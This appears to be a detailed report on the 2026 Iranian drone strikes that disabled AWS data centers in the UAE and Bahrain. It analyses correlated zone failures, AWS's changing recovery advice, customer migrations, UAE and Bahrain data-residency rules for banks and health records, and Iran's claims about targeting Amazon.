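Even 21.6% is too low if the zones share a cause of failure. The calculation treats the loss of each zone as independent, but the same air defenses protect all three. Suppose the defenses do well in half of all attacks, when each zone has a 10% chance of loss, and badly in the other half, when each has a 50% chance. The average for each zone is still 30%, but the region's chance of failure is 2.8% in the good case and 50% in the bad one, which averages 26.4%. If an attack always disabled either all the zones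 or none, the figure would be 30%, and the second and third zones would add no protection.

An attacker who knew the design could make the region fail more often with the same effort. If each of the three zones has a 30% chance of being disabled, an attack disables 0.9 zones on average. If attacks kept that same average but always disabled either exactly two zones or none, the region would fail 45% of the time.

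Planners who ignore the shared cause before a war will also underestimate the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an attack in the period, and each zone's chance of loss is again 30% with an attack and 1% without one. Each zone's overall chance of loss is then 2.45%. A planner who knew that number exactly but assumed zones fail independently would put the risk to the region at 0.18%. The correct figure is 1.1%, about six times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of an attack.

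TeleGeography argues that losing two zones simultaneously broke customers' standard recovery plans. This could happen without simultaneous strikes, as long as the second came before AWS had repaired the damage from the first. Once UAE zone 2 was down, the region needed both of the others, and with a 30% risk to each, the chance of losing at least one was 51%. Iran kept launching drones during the roughly 17 hours that the region had no spare zone. After an ordinary fire, the same gap would be a small risk, because another fire is unlikely to break out so soon in a different zone.

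### Water damage and repairs by software

On 1 March AWS repeatedly said it expected to restore zone 2 within hours, but by early morning on 2 March it had stopped giving an estimate. After zone 3 failed, it again estimated that recovery would take hours. At 6:22 p.m. it changed the estimate to at least a day, because it had to repair the buildings, cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities and make sure the sites were safe for its staff. When it confirmed the drone strikes, it called the recovery "prolonged".

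AWS wrote that the strikes had in some cases "required fire suppression activities that resulted in additional water damage", and Techzine reported on 3 March that the water was making recovery difficult. AWS did not say which sites had water damage, or whether the water came from hoses or sprinklers. Technicians have to dry and inspect wet electrical equipment before restoring power, because it can short-circuit, or corrode later even if it seems to work. Water can therefore put servers out of use in parts of a data center that the fire did not reach.

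AWS could not speed up the physical work, so it also tried to get services running without the damaged buildings. It changed S3's software so that the service could run on the remaining equipment, worked on the DynamoDB tables that had stopped accepting requests, and rerouted console traffic around the damaged sites. It gave priority to S3, DynamoDB and the tools customers could use to copy their data out.

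The console recovered fastest. AWS had partly restored it by 1:36 a.m. UAE time on 3 March and described it as operational by 1:04 p.m., although some pages still failed. DynamoDB was slower to recover. Overnight, AWS reported progress, not visible to customers, on DynamoDB's control plane, but at 1:04 p.m. it had "not yet seen meaningful improvement" in the service itself.

S3 recovered unevenly. Storing and listing files improved first, and by 4:58 p.m. on 3 March customers could store a new file and read it back. S3 could place new data on working machines, but many older files remained inaccessible because it could not read data from machines without power. AWS wrote that full access to the older files depended on restoring the damaged infrastructure. It did not say how well S3 protected the new files with only one of the region's three zones fully working.

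At 8:14 p.m. UAE time, AWS announced that it would send further updates on the UAE region directly to affected customers through their private dashboards. It soon announced the same for Bahrain. AWS had been publishing notices on the UAE region for a little over 51 hours. The next public notice came eight weeks later, on 30 April.

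## How customers were affected and moved out

Some AWS customers in the UAE were back in service by the evening of 3 March, when AWS stopped posting detailed public notices on the country. Others were waiting for AWS to restore power, and some were still waiting weeks later. The customers that recovered fastest generally had a copy of their data outside the damaged region.

### Who lost service

Customers of four UAE banks had trouble using banking apps or phone services on Monday 2 March, the day the second UAE zone failed. *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (Khan, 2026) reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's (ADCB) mobile app and contact center were unavailable and that First Abu Dhabi Bank's app was failing intermittently. Customers could not reach phone banking at Emirates NBD or Emirates Islamic, though Emirates NBD mentioned only "temporary delays".

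ADCB restored its app on 4 March, after a 48-hour disruption. Khan (2026) reported in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* that the bank's branches, cash machines, web banking and corporate platforms had kept working. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* pointed out that branches were little help to the thousands of manual workers who use their phones to collect wages and send money home. Workers who knew about ADCB's website or WhatsApp service could still have used those.

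ADCB blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" and did not name AWS. The timing is consistent with the AWS outage having caused the banks' problems, but does not prove it.

The link is clearer for Careem, the ride-hailing and delivery company. Its chief executive, Mudassir Sheikha, said an "external AWS UAE outage" had affected some of its services, according to PYMNTS. Careem was fully operational by Tuesday 3 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. TeleGeography wrote that Careem's outage severely disrupted the lives of millions of UAE residents. That is probably an exaggeration, since Sheikha said the outage affected some services and it lasted two days at most.

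The delivery company Talabat, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the trading app Sarwa also had outages or slow service. All were running again by about 4 March, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. EnterpriseAM reported that companies were recovering as they moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia, but did not specify where each company moved.

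Much less is known about how the strikes affected public bodies. EnterpriseAM's *Dubai's data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* lists local government agencies among AWS's customers but doesn't name any that lost service. This is a large gap because Bahrain's government had planned to move most of its computing to AWS.

### How AWS's advice changed

In less than 44 hours, AWS went from recommending that customers use another zone to urging them to move their workloads out of the Middle East. The table shows its notices on the UAE.

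| UTC | AWS's advice to customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 13:19 | Use the other UAE zones |
| 1 March, 15:09 | For immediate recovery, rebuild in another UAE zone or another region |
| 2 March, 06:46 | Switch to another region if you can |
| 2 March, 14:22 | Carry out disaster recovery plans and restore remote backups in another region, "ideally in Europe" |
| 3 March, 00:19 | Consider moving anything that runs in the Middle East |
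| 3 March, 09:04 | AWS "strongly" recommends moving it now |

The first advice was reasonable for a fire, but it led some customers to rebuild in UAE zone 3 on 1 March, and they lost the new servers the following morning.

AWS at first told customers to move because repairs would take time. From 3 March, when it confirmed the drone strikes, it also warned that conditions in the Middle East remained "unpredictable", which applied equally to sites that no drone had hit. In the same notice, AWS added the United States and Asia Pacific to Europe as possible destinations and told customers to consider signal delay and data residency rules when choosing. It did not explain why it had first preferred Europe.

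On the morning of 3 March, AWS encouraged customers in Bahrain to copy their S3 files to another region and linked to a short program that would set up the copying. At 14:02 UTC it was still suggesting that they start replacement servers in Bahrain's two working zones or in another region, although five hours earlier it had used its UAE notice to urge all customers in the Middle East to move their workloads out. AWS did not add that advice to its Bahrain notices until 16:40.

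### How an emergency move works

AWS also published a series of guides for customers who were leaving. It last updated the main one, *How do I migrate my services to another region?* (2026), on 6 March, three days after its strongest recommendation. An emergency move has roughly five steps:

1. **Find what is still readable.** Customers list their servers, disks, databases and files and test which ones respond. A list alone can mislead: for a time, UAE customers could see the names of older S3 files that they could not open.
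2. **Restore backups from elsewhere.** For a virtual server, AWS's *How do I migrate my Compute and Container resources to another region?* tells customers to create a disk from a snapshot in the new region, start a server and attach the disk. The restored server is only as current as the snapshot.
3. **Copy live data.** This recovers changes made since the last backup, if the original still works. Large copies are slow: 100 terabytes takes more than nine days at 1 gigabit per second, and nearly a day at 10. If the application keeps running during the copy, its owner also has to transfer the changes made in the meantime.
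4. **Recreate keys and settings.** Encryption keys, stored passwords and many configuration values belong to one region. Customers also have to rebuild their networks and access rules in the new one.
5. **Redirect users.** An Elastic IP address works in only one region, so customers change their DNS records, which tell browsers and apps the address behind a name.

Each step can fail if something it needs is in the damaged region. On 2 March, for example, the web-hosting company Cloudways told customers in both countries that their backups were in the same region as their servers, so recovery depended on AWS (*System Status*, 2026). A week later Cloudways was still waiting. It also said that two of Bahrain's three data centers had lost power, but the AWS log shows only one failed zone there at the time.

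Even with an intact backup, a customer cannot copy an encrypted snapshot abroad if the key service in the original region is down. AWS's key service normally keeps a key inside its region and decrypts data there on request, so it has to unlock the snapshot before the new region can encrypt it with a different key. Creating a new key doesn't help, because it cannot decrypt data encrypted with the old one. AWS offers keys with copies in several regions, but the customer has to choose that option when creating the key. The AWS log lists the key service among the affected services in both the UAE and Bahrain, but contains no report of lost keys.

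The control plane matters because copying a snapshot, exporting a database and starting a server are all requests to it. In bubbles.town's *When "Multi-Region Strategy" Means "Outrunning a Military Conflict"*, a software consultant whose client had millions of users in seven countries describes spending about a week moving the client's platform from Bahrain to Europe by hand, because every automated migration tool was broken. This is one person's account, but AWS's *How do I copy an EBS Snapshot to another region* also offered customers a more laborious method, which was to transfer a disk snapshot block by block and then check that the copy matched.

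Customers who could make these requests still needed free machines. By the evening of 1 March, AWS was telling customers in the undamaged UAE zones to retry or accept a different type of server. Spare capacity runs out quickly when zones fail. If three equal zones are each 60% full and one fails, moving its work to the other two fills them to 90%. If a second fails, the last one would need 180% of its capacity. Bahrain had lost one zone by 2 March, so it had little room for customers from the UAE, even before counting its own customers. Cloudways described its remaining capacity in both countries as overloaded. Regions in Europe were a better destination partly because they had not lost any machines.

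### Companies that build on AWS

Many businesses use AWS indirectly, through software companies that run their products on it. These companies publish dated customer notices that record the moves in more detail than the press did.

Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) is the fullest record. Kong's Konnect service manages gateways, the programs that pass requests between a company's applications. Its Middle East version ran in the UAE region. After the first strike, it partly recovered twice, then began failing again at 06:31 UTC on 2 March, around when zone 3 failed.

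AWS told UAE customers to move to another region, ideally in Europe. An hour later, at 15:26, Kong announced that it was moving to Bahrain's two working zones and expected to finish within a few hours. By 17:26 Kong had found that critical AWS services in Bahrain were not responding, even though AWS had reported that its server and networking functions there were working again. Kong set up a read-only copy of its control plane so that customers' gateways could at least download their settings. The AWS services it needed started working at about 19:00, and most of Konnect was back by 21:50, about 15 hours after the second failure.

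Kong's customers were less affected because their gateways kept handling traffic without needing minute-to-minute access to Konnect's control plane, a property called static stability. After the move, Kong's usage statistics ran hours late, and until 5 March one set of DNS records still pointed to the failed region, causing errors for some customers.

Kong was able to use Bahrain for about three weeks. Errors rose again on 23 March, and on 2 April Kong declared an outage of unknown length and told customers to move to its sites in Europe, Australia, India or the United States. Kong did not explain why it had chosen Bahrain. It may have wanted to keep customers' data in the Gulf, as some customers may have been legally required to do.

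Alkira, which connects companies' networks across clouds, also noticed trouble in a second Bahrain zone at 13:07 UTC on 23 March, according to IsDown's *Outage in Alkira* (2026). AWS dates the disruption of a second zone to April, but the reports from Alkira and Kong suggest that customers felt the effects at least a week earlier. Alkira passed on AWS's advice to leave but reported no move of its own.

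The Pakistani payment app SadaPay was still running in Bahrain when this happened. On 24 March it told users that conditions had worsened overnight and the whole app was down, according to Dawn's *Sadapay says app unavailable after Amazon Web Services disrupted in Bahrain*. On 27 March it announced a full recovery and said customers' money had been safe throughout, according to HUM News English's *Bahrain strike disrupts AWS, SadaPay restores services after days-long outage* (2026). The recovery came three weeks after AWS had strongly recommended that customers leave.

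Other companies left the move to their customers, and their advice was sometimes out of date. Red Hat offers a platform on AWS for running applications packaged in containers. At 13:37 UTC on 2 March, Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) named both failed UAE zones and advised customers to use another. Only one was left, and AWS had said nearly seven hours earlier that nobody could start new servers anywhere in the region. Red Hat began recommending remote backups and European regions at 17:52, three and a half hours after AWS did. Aiven, which runs databases for other companies, recommended leaving the UAE while only one zone was down. It then stopped customers from creating new services there, and later in Bahrain, but those who already had databases in either country still had to move them.

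Several companies waited. AutoRABIT's *AWS ME-CENTRAL-1 Region Outage (UAE)* (2026) lists an outage from 2 to 14 March and describes the company as dependent on AWS's recovery. The UAE version of Cisco's AI security product was still out on 12 March, according to Cisco's *Service outage in UAE region* (2026). After the second zone failed, users of Minimum's software could view data but not change it. On 17 March, Minimum's *Service Disruption in UAE region* (2026) first reported a successful move to another region, though the move may have happened earlier.

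Customers with an up-to-date copy already running elsewhere avoided most of this. At 14:07 UTC on 1 March, an hour before AWS first suggested another region, Snowflake told customers who replicated their data to switch to their copies. They could do this without finding free machines in the Gulf or retrieving data from the damaged buildings. EnterpriseAM had a less current copy, which also helped. Its website was down for more than a day, then ran from that backup in another country while staff restored the missing data by hand from their office systems.

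*Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), from the database company MongoDB, reported on 2 March that customers with copies in several regions might see little or no impact, while databases that ran only in the UAE might be completely unavailable. MongoDB usually keeps three copies of a database, and the database stops accepting changes when two are lost. Customers who had lost two copies could add voting copies in another region to restore the majority, which was quicker than moving the whole database.

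MongoDB databases in Bahrain were still working on 2 March, when the company advised customers to send extra snapshots of them to a different region. On 26 March MongoDB reported that customers could no longer modify their Bahrain databases, and by 1 April they could not move or restore them either. MongoDB had no way to recover data that existed only there.

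## Rules that keep data in the country and Amazon's advice to move it

A copy of their data abroad was the best protection customers could have in March 2026, but some customers in the UAE needed permission to keep one. AWS first mentioned residency rules on 3 March, when it told customers to consider them in choosing among its sites in Europe, Asia Pacific and the United States. None of those sites was an option for a customer required to keep data in the UAE. AWS had only one region in the country, and UAE law treated Bahrain like any other foreign country. On 30 April, AWS told customers in the UAE to move everything they could still reach, without mentioning residency.

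Most private companies were probably free to follow this advice, because the strict rules apply mainly to banks, payment companies and health care providers. Other customers had promised in contracts to keep data in the country, but they could move it if the other party agreed to change the contract.

### General data-protection laws

The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) took effect in January 2022. It does not require companies to store personal data in the UAE. They may send it to a country that has a comparable law and a regulator to enforce it, or one that has a data-protection treaty with the UAE. They may send it elsewhere on several other grounds:

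- a contract that binds the recipient to the UAE's standards
- the explicit consent of the person concerned, unless the transfer conflicts with the state's public or security interests
- the need to carry out a contract with that person
- the protection of the public interest

A delivery company that moved its customers' order records to Germany could probably rely on at least one of these. The law also requires companies to have ways to retrieve personal data after a technical failure, which is a reason to keep a distant copy.

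The government was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months. They had still not appeared by June 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), which also described enforcement as elusive. Companies have six months to comply once the regulations appear, so that period had not started when the drones hit.

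The law does not cover government data, health and banking data that have their own legislation, or companies in free zones with their own data-protection laws. These zones include the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, financial districts with their own regulators and commercial courts. Clifford Chance's *New UAE Data Protection Law* (2021) describes the federal approach to transfers as similar to the approach in these two zones and the European Union. Companies in both zones can send personal data to countries with adequate protection, or elsewhere under safeguards such as standard contract terms. The Abu Dhabi zone's rules apply to companies established there, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), so those companies still have to follow them if they move their servers to Europe.

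Bahrain's Personal Data Protection Law, passed in 2018, also regulates transfers without requiring companies to store data in the country. Companies can send data to countries on an official list. For other countries, they need the data-protection authority's permission or a ground such as the person's consent. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook requires banks to keep their records accessible from within Bahrain, unless the central bank agrees otherwise. Banks can meet this requirement with servers in another country, as long as the connection works. They also need the central bank's approval before outsourcing important functions.

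### Banks and payment companies

The Central Bank of the UAE has stricter rules. Its *Outsourcing Regulation for Banks* (2021) is built around the "Master System of Record", which is all the data a bank needs for its core activities, including confidential customer data. The last two rows of the table come from the central bank's *Article (30): Protection of Payment and Personal Data*, which covers companies that handle payment tokens, a form of digital money, and its *Data Movement, Database and Back-up* (2018), which covers money-exchange houses.

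| Company | What must stay in the UAE | What may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The master record, at all times | Copies of customer data, with central bank approval and the customer's prior written consent |
| Branch of a foreign bank | With central bank approval, only a copy of the master record, updated at least daily | The main record, with the same approval and consent for customer data |
| Payment company | Personal and payment data | The storage clause gives no exception |
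| Payment-token company | Personal data | Data that the central bank allows the company to keep abroad |
| Exchange house | The customer and transaction database | The storage clause gives no exception |

The bank rule allows a second copy abroad but makes one hard to set up. The country that holds the copy must protect the data at least as well as the UAE does, and its laws must not limit the central bank's access. Customers must also acknowledge in writing that foreign legal proceedings could expose their data.

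Consent is probably the hardest condition to meet in an emergency. If 90% of a bank's million customers sign, the copy abroad lacks 100,000 accounts and can show only one side of any payment between a customer who signed and one who did not. The bank could not balance its books from that copy. A bank can avoid the problem by collecting consent when customers open their accounts, but it has to do this years before it needs the copy.

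The same regulation directs banks to consider whether political change or poor infrastructure could stop a foreign provider from doing its job. Its section on foreign outsourcing therefore treats other countries as the source of risk. A more general clause requires disaster recovery plans for every critical function a bank outsources, including those outsourced within the UAE.

Payment companies have duties that are harder to combine. They must store data in the UAE, keep a backup in a "separate location" and place their recovery sites far enough apart to avoid "being affected by the same disaster". The rules do not specify whether the backup may be abroad. If it must stay in the UAE, a company needs two sites there that the same war would not threaten, and in March 2026 there were probably no such sites.

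### Health records

The UAE government's *Federal Law No. (2) of 2019* (2019) comes closest to a ban on moving data out of the country. It prohibits storing or transferring health data abroad if the data relates to care in the UAE, unless a health authority issues a decision allowing it. The law also applies in the free zones. Providers must keep records for at least 25 years after a patient's last procedure and make sure the data stays available to authorized users.

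A later ministerial decision, Resolution 51 of 2021, allows exceptions for particular purposes, such as insurance claims and laboratory tests abroad. In an early assessment, *The Federal Law regulating the Use of Information and Communication Technology*, the law firm Al Tamimi expected the scope for approvals to be "very limited". It also noted that remote health care providers need a server inside the country for their records and backups.

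The fine for breaking the export ban is 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams (about $136,000 to $191,000), far less than a large hospital group could lose if its records disappeared. But a health authority can also suspend a provider from the national health-data system for up to six months, so sending records abroad without permission would be a serious risk even for a provider that could easily pay the fine. It is not publicly known whether the AWS outage cut off any patient records.

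### A bank with copies in two damaged zones

A hypothetical UAE bank, not a branch of a foreign one, kept its master record in UAE zone 2 and its only backup, an identical copy, in zone 3. After the second of these zones also failed on the morning of 2 March, the bank could read neither copy.

The bank could wait for AWS without seeking permission, but the regulation makes banks fully responsible for the risks of anything they outsource. A bank that cannot reach its master record can also hardly maintain it "continuously". The wait would have been much longer than AWS first suggested. In September, AWS gave up on data stored only in zone 2 and was still trying to recover resources in zone 3.

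The bank could also rebuild inside the UAE, on its own machines or with another provider. The data would stay in the country, so the bank would not need its customers' consent to a foreign transfer. It would need the central bank's non-objection to a major new outsourcing contract. Chambers' *Customer Data Protection in the UAE Banking Sector* describes this step. The bank could not have rebuilt immediately in the undamaged UAE zone 1, because customers could not start new servers there on 2 March. Wherever it rebuilt, the bank would have to reconstruct account balances from records that survived elsewhere, such as statements, card-network records and other banks' payment records.

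The bank's third choice was to move its data abroad. It would have needed the central bank's approval and its customers' written consent, and it would still have had to restore a master record in the UAE. But on 2 March it had no readable data to send. Permission would have helped only if AWS had restored access to one of the copies, perhaps briefly, and the bank had needed to get the data out before another strike.

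Meanwhile, the bank could run services from another country if they used no customer data. For example, it could host a website there with branch hours and emergency phone numbers without approval to transfer confidential data, but customers could not use the site to check a balance or send money.

Under the exception for foreign branches, a foreign bank's branch could have kept its main record at head office and only a daily copy in the UAE, if the central bank had approved. Losing both zones would then have destroyed only the copy, which the branch could have replaced. Local banks could get this protection against war only with customer consent.

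The residency rule therefore did most of its harm to the invented bank before the war, by making a foreign backup hard to arrange. The rule was not the only reason for the bank's trouble, because the bank could have kept a third copy inside the country in zone 1, which no drone had hit by 2 March.

### What regulators did in 2026

On 5 March the governor of the Central Bank of the UAE said banks were operating normally and "without disruption nationwide", according to the bank's *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable* (2026). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had restored its mobile app only the day before.

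By 10 March the central bank had sent banks short-term no-objection certificates that let them move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which cited the trade magazine The Banker. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities* also described the permission as temporary and limited to some cloud functions. It added, citing Reuters, that companies hit by the outage planned to redirect traffic, preferably to India and Singapore.

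Bank executives described a narrower process to the news site Unlock Blockchain. They said the central bank was individually considering requests to run disaster-recovery systems abroad, without naming preferred countries or permanently changing its policy. Some banks had asked as a precaution, although the strikes had not affected their systems.

There is no known public text of the certificates or general notice of the relief, so its exact terms are uncertain. It is also unclear from press accounts how long the permission lasted or whether customers still had to consent in writing. The regulation already let the central bank approve transfers, so the certificates may have been a faster use of that power rather than a waiver of the rule. If customers still had to consent, the relief mainly helped banks that had already collected signatures.

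MEED's *UAE central bank launches resilience package* describes the central bank's best-known wartime measure, a program announced on 17 March that gave banks easier access to cash, lower capital buffers and more time before they had to classify loans as troubled. The program did not address where data is stored. The governor reviewed it with bank chief executives on 10 April, according to the Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE Governor Convenes CEOs of Banks Operating in the UAE* (2026).

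Semafor found no similar loosening elsewhere in the Gulf as of 10 March. No waiver from Bahrain's regulators, or from UAE health authorities for patient records, has become public since. AWS wrote in September that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, which suggests that residency rules did not stop most of them from moving. AWS did not give separate figures for banks or hospitals.

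### Backups abroad and the case for residency

Governments have practical reasons to keep data within their borders. A bank supervisor can send inspectors to a building in Abu Dhabi and demand records there. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2021) allows the supervisor to exercise its powers outside the country through the other state's authorities. Those authorities might respond slowly or refuse, and a foreign court could order a provider to hand over customers' accounts.

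Keeping data in the country protects it less when the provider is American. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require a company under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the servers are. Moving a database from an AWS data center in the UAE to one in Germany makes the data subject to German and European law, but AWS was already subject to US jurisdiction. Customers can reduce this risk by encrypting the data and keeping the keys themselves.

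Encryption could also avoid much of the conflict over backups. A bank could store an encrypted copy in Europe and keep the keys in the UAE, so that neither the cloud company nor a foreign court could read the copy on its own. The central bank's definition of confidential data depends on whether someone with access to the data can identify the customer, so a bank could argue that an encrypted copy is not confidential if its host has no key. This argument is untested, and a cautious bank would ask the central bank first.

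The encryption keys must survive too. They take up very little space, so a bank can keep several copies in secure hardware at different sites. But to run its services from the foreign copy of its data, the bank has to decrypt the data there, which brings back the legal exposure. It could prepare for this by asking the central bank to approve in advance the conditions under which it may use the keys abroad.

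Keeping a backup in a friendly state is simpler if the two governments agree on access. The other Gulf states would be natural partners politically, but Iran had fired on all of them. A UAE backup in Bahrain, for example, would have been exposed to the same attacker. A more distant country would be safer, even if its laws are less familiar.

A "data embassy" gives such a backup stronger legal protection. The host country agrees to treat another state's servers somewhat like an embassy, so the host's officials cannot access or search them without permission. Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and put copies of important government databases in a data center run by the Luxembourg state. Bahrain passed a decree in 2018 that lets foreign customers store data in Bahrain under their own country's law, but the decree was meant to attract foreign data and did not arrange for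 Bahrain's own data to be stored abroad.

Data embassies suit population registers and court records better than company data. They require an agreement between states, which takes time to negotiate, and a private bank would need that agreement to cover its data. They also protect servers from the host country's officials, but not from every legal claim. If an American company ran the servers, the two governments would still have to deal with US law. Estonia avoided that problem by using a state-run site.

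Adding a second provider inside the UAE would fit the existing rules best. The central bank and Core42, a cloud company owned by G42, have launched a "sovereign financial cloud" for licensed financial institutions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A bank that used both AWS and Core42 would be less exposed to a failure at either company. Both companies' data centers would still depend on the same air defenses, so a second provider would help more against a strike on one company than against a long campaign.

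Outposts, AWS's own option for customers that must keep data in the country, was less independent. AWS installs its equipment in a building the customer chooses, but an Outpost relies on a nearby AWS region for much of its management. The AWS status log lists Outposts among the services the UAE outage disrupted, so a bank could have had trouble managing undamaged machines in its own building.

Ideally, a bank would keep a full record at home, preferably with two providers, and an encrypted copy well outside the range of the war. The supervisor would keep most of its control, and the bank would not have all its copies in one country. A modest change to the UAE's bank regulation would make this practical. The central bank could exempt encrypted backups from the need for each customer's consent, as long as the keys stay in the UAE until the central bank approves their use abroad.

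## Iran's claims, threats and further attacks, March and April 2026

Further attacks on AWS after those of 1 and 2 March made a backup outside the Gulf more valuable. Amazon confirmed on 23 March that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again, and on 1 April an Iranian strike reportedly damaged an Amazon facility there. Iran also made several claims and threats, which some press accounts confused with each other. The table separates what Iran threatened or claimed from what others confirmed.

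| Date | Iranian threat or claim | Confirmation from others |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | No known claim at the time | AWS: direct hits on two UAE sites, and a strike near a Bahrain site |
| About 4 March | Claim: deliberate strikes on Amazon and Microsoft | None for Microsoft |
| March, before the 24th | Threat: a list that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia offices | Not applicable |
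| 23 March | No claim in the main agency reports | Amazon: drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region |
| 31 March | Threat: 18 companies, not including Amazon | Not applicable |
| 1–2 April | Claim: Amazon's Bahrain center "destroyed" | Bahrain: an Iranian attack set fire to an unnamed company's facility |
| 21–24 July | Claims: Amazon's remaining Bahrain sites destroyed | Satellite images: damage at two sites, extent unknown |

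### The claim carried by Fars

On or about 4 March, Fars, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards (IRGC), posted on Telegram that Iran had attacked the AWS sites on purpose. TechRadar published a translation in *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. Fars wrote that the aim was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. It described two direct hits in the UAE and "serious physical damage" at a third site in Bahrain, though some accounts apply its statement only to Bahrain.

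The IRGC's stated aim of discovering the data centers' role is a strange reason to attack them, because an explosion does not reveal what the servers were doing. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says it is unclear how the IRGC hoped to learn this from a physical attack. The IRGC may have meant to watch whether American operations slowed afterwards. TechRadar used Google Translate, so the original Persian may also have meant something closer to exposing the sites' role than discovering it.

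The claim is weaker evidence of intent because it came after AWS had described all three strikes on 3 March. In the published translation, Fars added nothing that only the attacker would know, such as the type of drone or the reason for choosing those buildings. The German technology news site heise noted that Iran might have been justifying accidental hits after the fact. AWS declined to comment.

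Fars also claimed that the attacks on Amazon and Microsoft had dealt "a serious blow" to the enemy's technology and information infrastructure. It did not say where or how Iran had hit Microsoft. heise found no reports of disruption at Microsoft, and all services of the company's Azure cloud were working in the Middle East. A drone could have hit a Microsoft office without interrupting Azure, but that would not have been a serious blow to infrastructure.

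### What the US military ran on Amazon's cloud

Iran was right that the American military uses AWS. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are all contractors on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main contract for commercial cloud services. AWS also runs Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports from several news organizations that the US military used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran.

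*Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites a Washington Post report that the Maven Smart System, with Claude built into it, helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Maven is targeting and logistics software made by the American company Palantir. Human analysts check its output in life-and-death decisions. In earlier exercises, Maven had cut the targeting process from 12 hours to less than a minute, and 20 people did work that had previously taken 2,000.

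The Trump administration had recently labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the company. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military would keep using Anthropic's model, Claude, for up to six months, so the military may still have been using it when the war began.

None of this shows that the damaged buildings handled military work. Just Security found no public information on whether the United States, or any other country in the war, used these data centers. US rules make American military use less likely. Cloud contractors must store US military data inside the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or an authorized official approves another location. The AWS sites were not on American bases, so storing such data there would have required special approval, and Just Security knew of no such approval. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*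 also says that the military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS. Wartime targeting relies heavily on classified information, which the military would be even less likely to store in a commercial building abroad.

Just Security considered it more likely that a military would use Gulf data centers to run AI than to store data, because distance delays signals. For a language model, the advantage of a nearby data center is small. Bahrain is about 11,000 km from the US East Coast, so a signal in glass fiber needs at least 55 milliseconds each way. An analyst who waits several seconds for a model to write an assessment would not notice the extra tenth of a second for the round trip. A system that steers a weapon in flight might need a much closer computer, but militaries often put such computers on the weapon or at a nearby base.

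The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025. Israel also used Amazon's cloud. Iran therefore had some grounds to suspect that a commercial data center abroad might hold military data. But the Dutch servers were thousands of kilometers from the fighting, so being close to Iran did not make the Gulf sites more suspicious than AWS sites elsewhere.

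The armed forces of the UAE and Bahrain might also have used the sites, but there is no public evidence either way. It is also unknown whether the strikes interrupted any military computing. The public evidence supports Iran's accusation about Amazon as a company, but not about the buildings Iran hit. Whether military use would have made those buildings lawful targets is a separate legal question.

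### Deliberate attack, miss or debris

The two UAE sites were most likely attacked deliberately. The direct hits were in separate availability zones, so one stray drone cannot explain both.

A rough calculation with invented areas shows how unlikely two accidental hits would be. Suppose the 44 drones that the UAE had not shot down by the evening of 2 March all fell at random over 1,000 square km of towns and industrial land, of which AWS's buildings covered 0.2 square km. Each drone would have a 1-in-5,000 chance of hitting AWS, and the chance of at least two hits would be about 1 in 26,000.

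Drones don't fall at random, though. The only AWS site that the satellite-imagery firm SynMax found visibly damaged was in the Khalifa Industrial Zone, and Iran may have been aiming at other targets in such industrial areas. If that made each drone ten times as likely to hit AWS, the chance of two accidental hits would rise to about 1 in 280. It would rise further if the calculation included every American company whose damaged building would have looked like a deliberate target. Two accidental hits would still be very unlikely, unless AWS's buildings stood right beside something Iran was attacking.

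The Bahrain strike in March is harder to judge. AWS described it as "a drone strike in close proximity to one of our facilities", which could mean at least three things:

- A drone aimed at the data center narrowly missed it.
- A drone hit something else nearby, as its operators intended, and the blast damaged the data center.
- Air defenses or a fault brought down a drone that was heading elsewhere.

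Just Security did not choose between a near miss and collateral damage. Falling weapons were a real possibility, because AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) reported that "stray weaponry" had damaged several Gulf cities. Satellite images do not help much. SynMax's images apparently either did not show one of the two direct hits in the UAE or were taken too early to show it, so they could easily have failed to show damage from a nearby explosion in Bahrain.

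The direct hits in the UAE make it somewhat more likely that the Bahrain incident was a near miss than an unrelated accident. Iran's attacks on Amazon sites in Bahrain later in the year are weaker evidence, because Iran might have aimed at Amazon from the start, or it might have hit the first Bahrain site by chance and made Amazon a target after seeing how much attention the outage received.

### A second disruption in Bahrain

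On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that the war had "disrupted" its Bahrain region through drone activity in the area. *Amazon Says AWS's Bahrain Region Disrupted Following Drone Activity* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Amazon made the statement only after Reuters asked, and that AWS had not updated its public status page by that night. Amazon did not immediately say whether a drone had hit its facility directly or strikes nearby had caused the damage, and it gave no estimate of how long the disruption would last.

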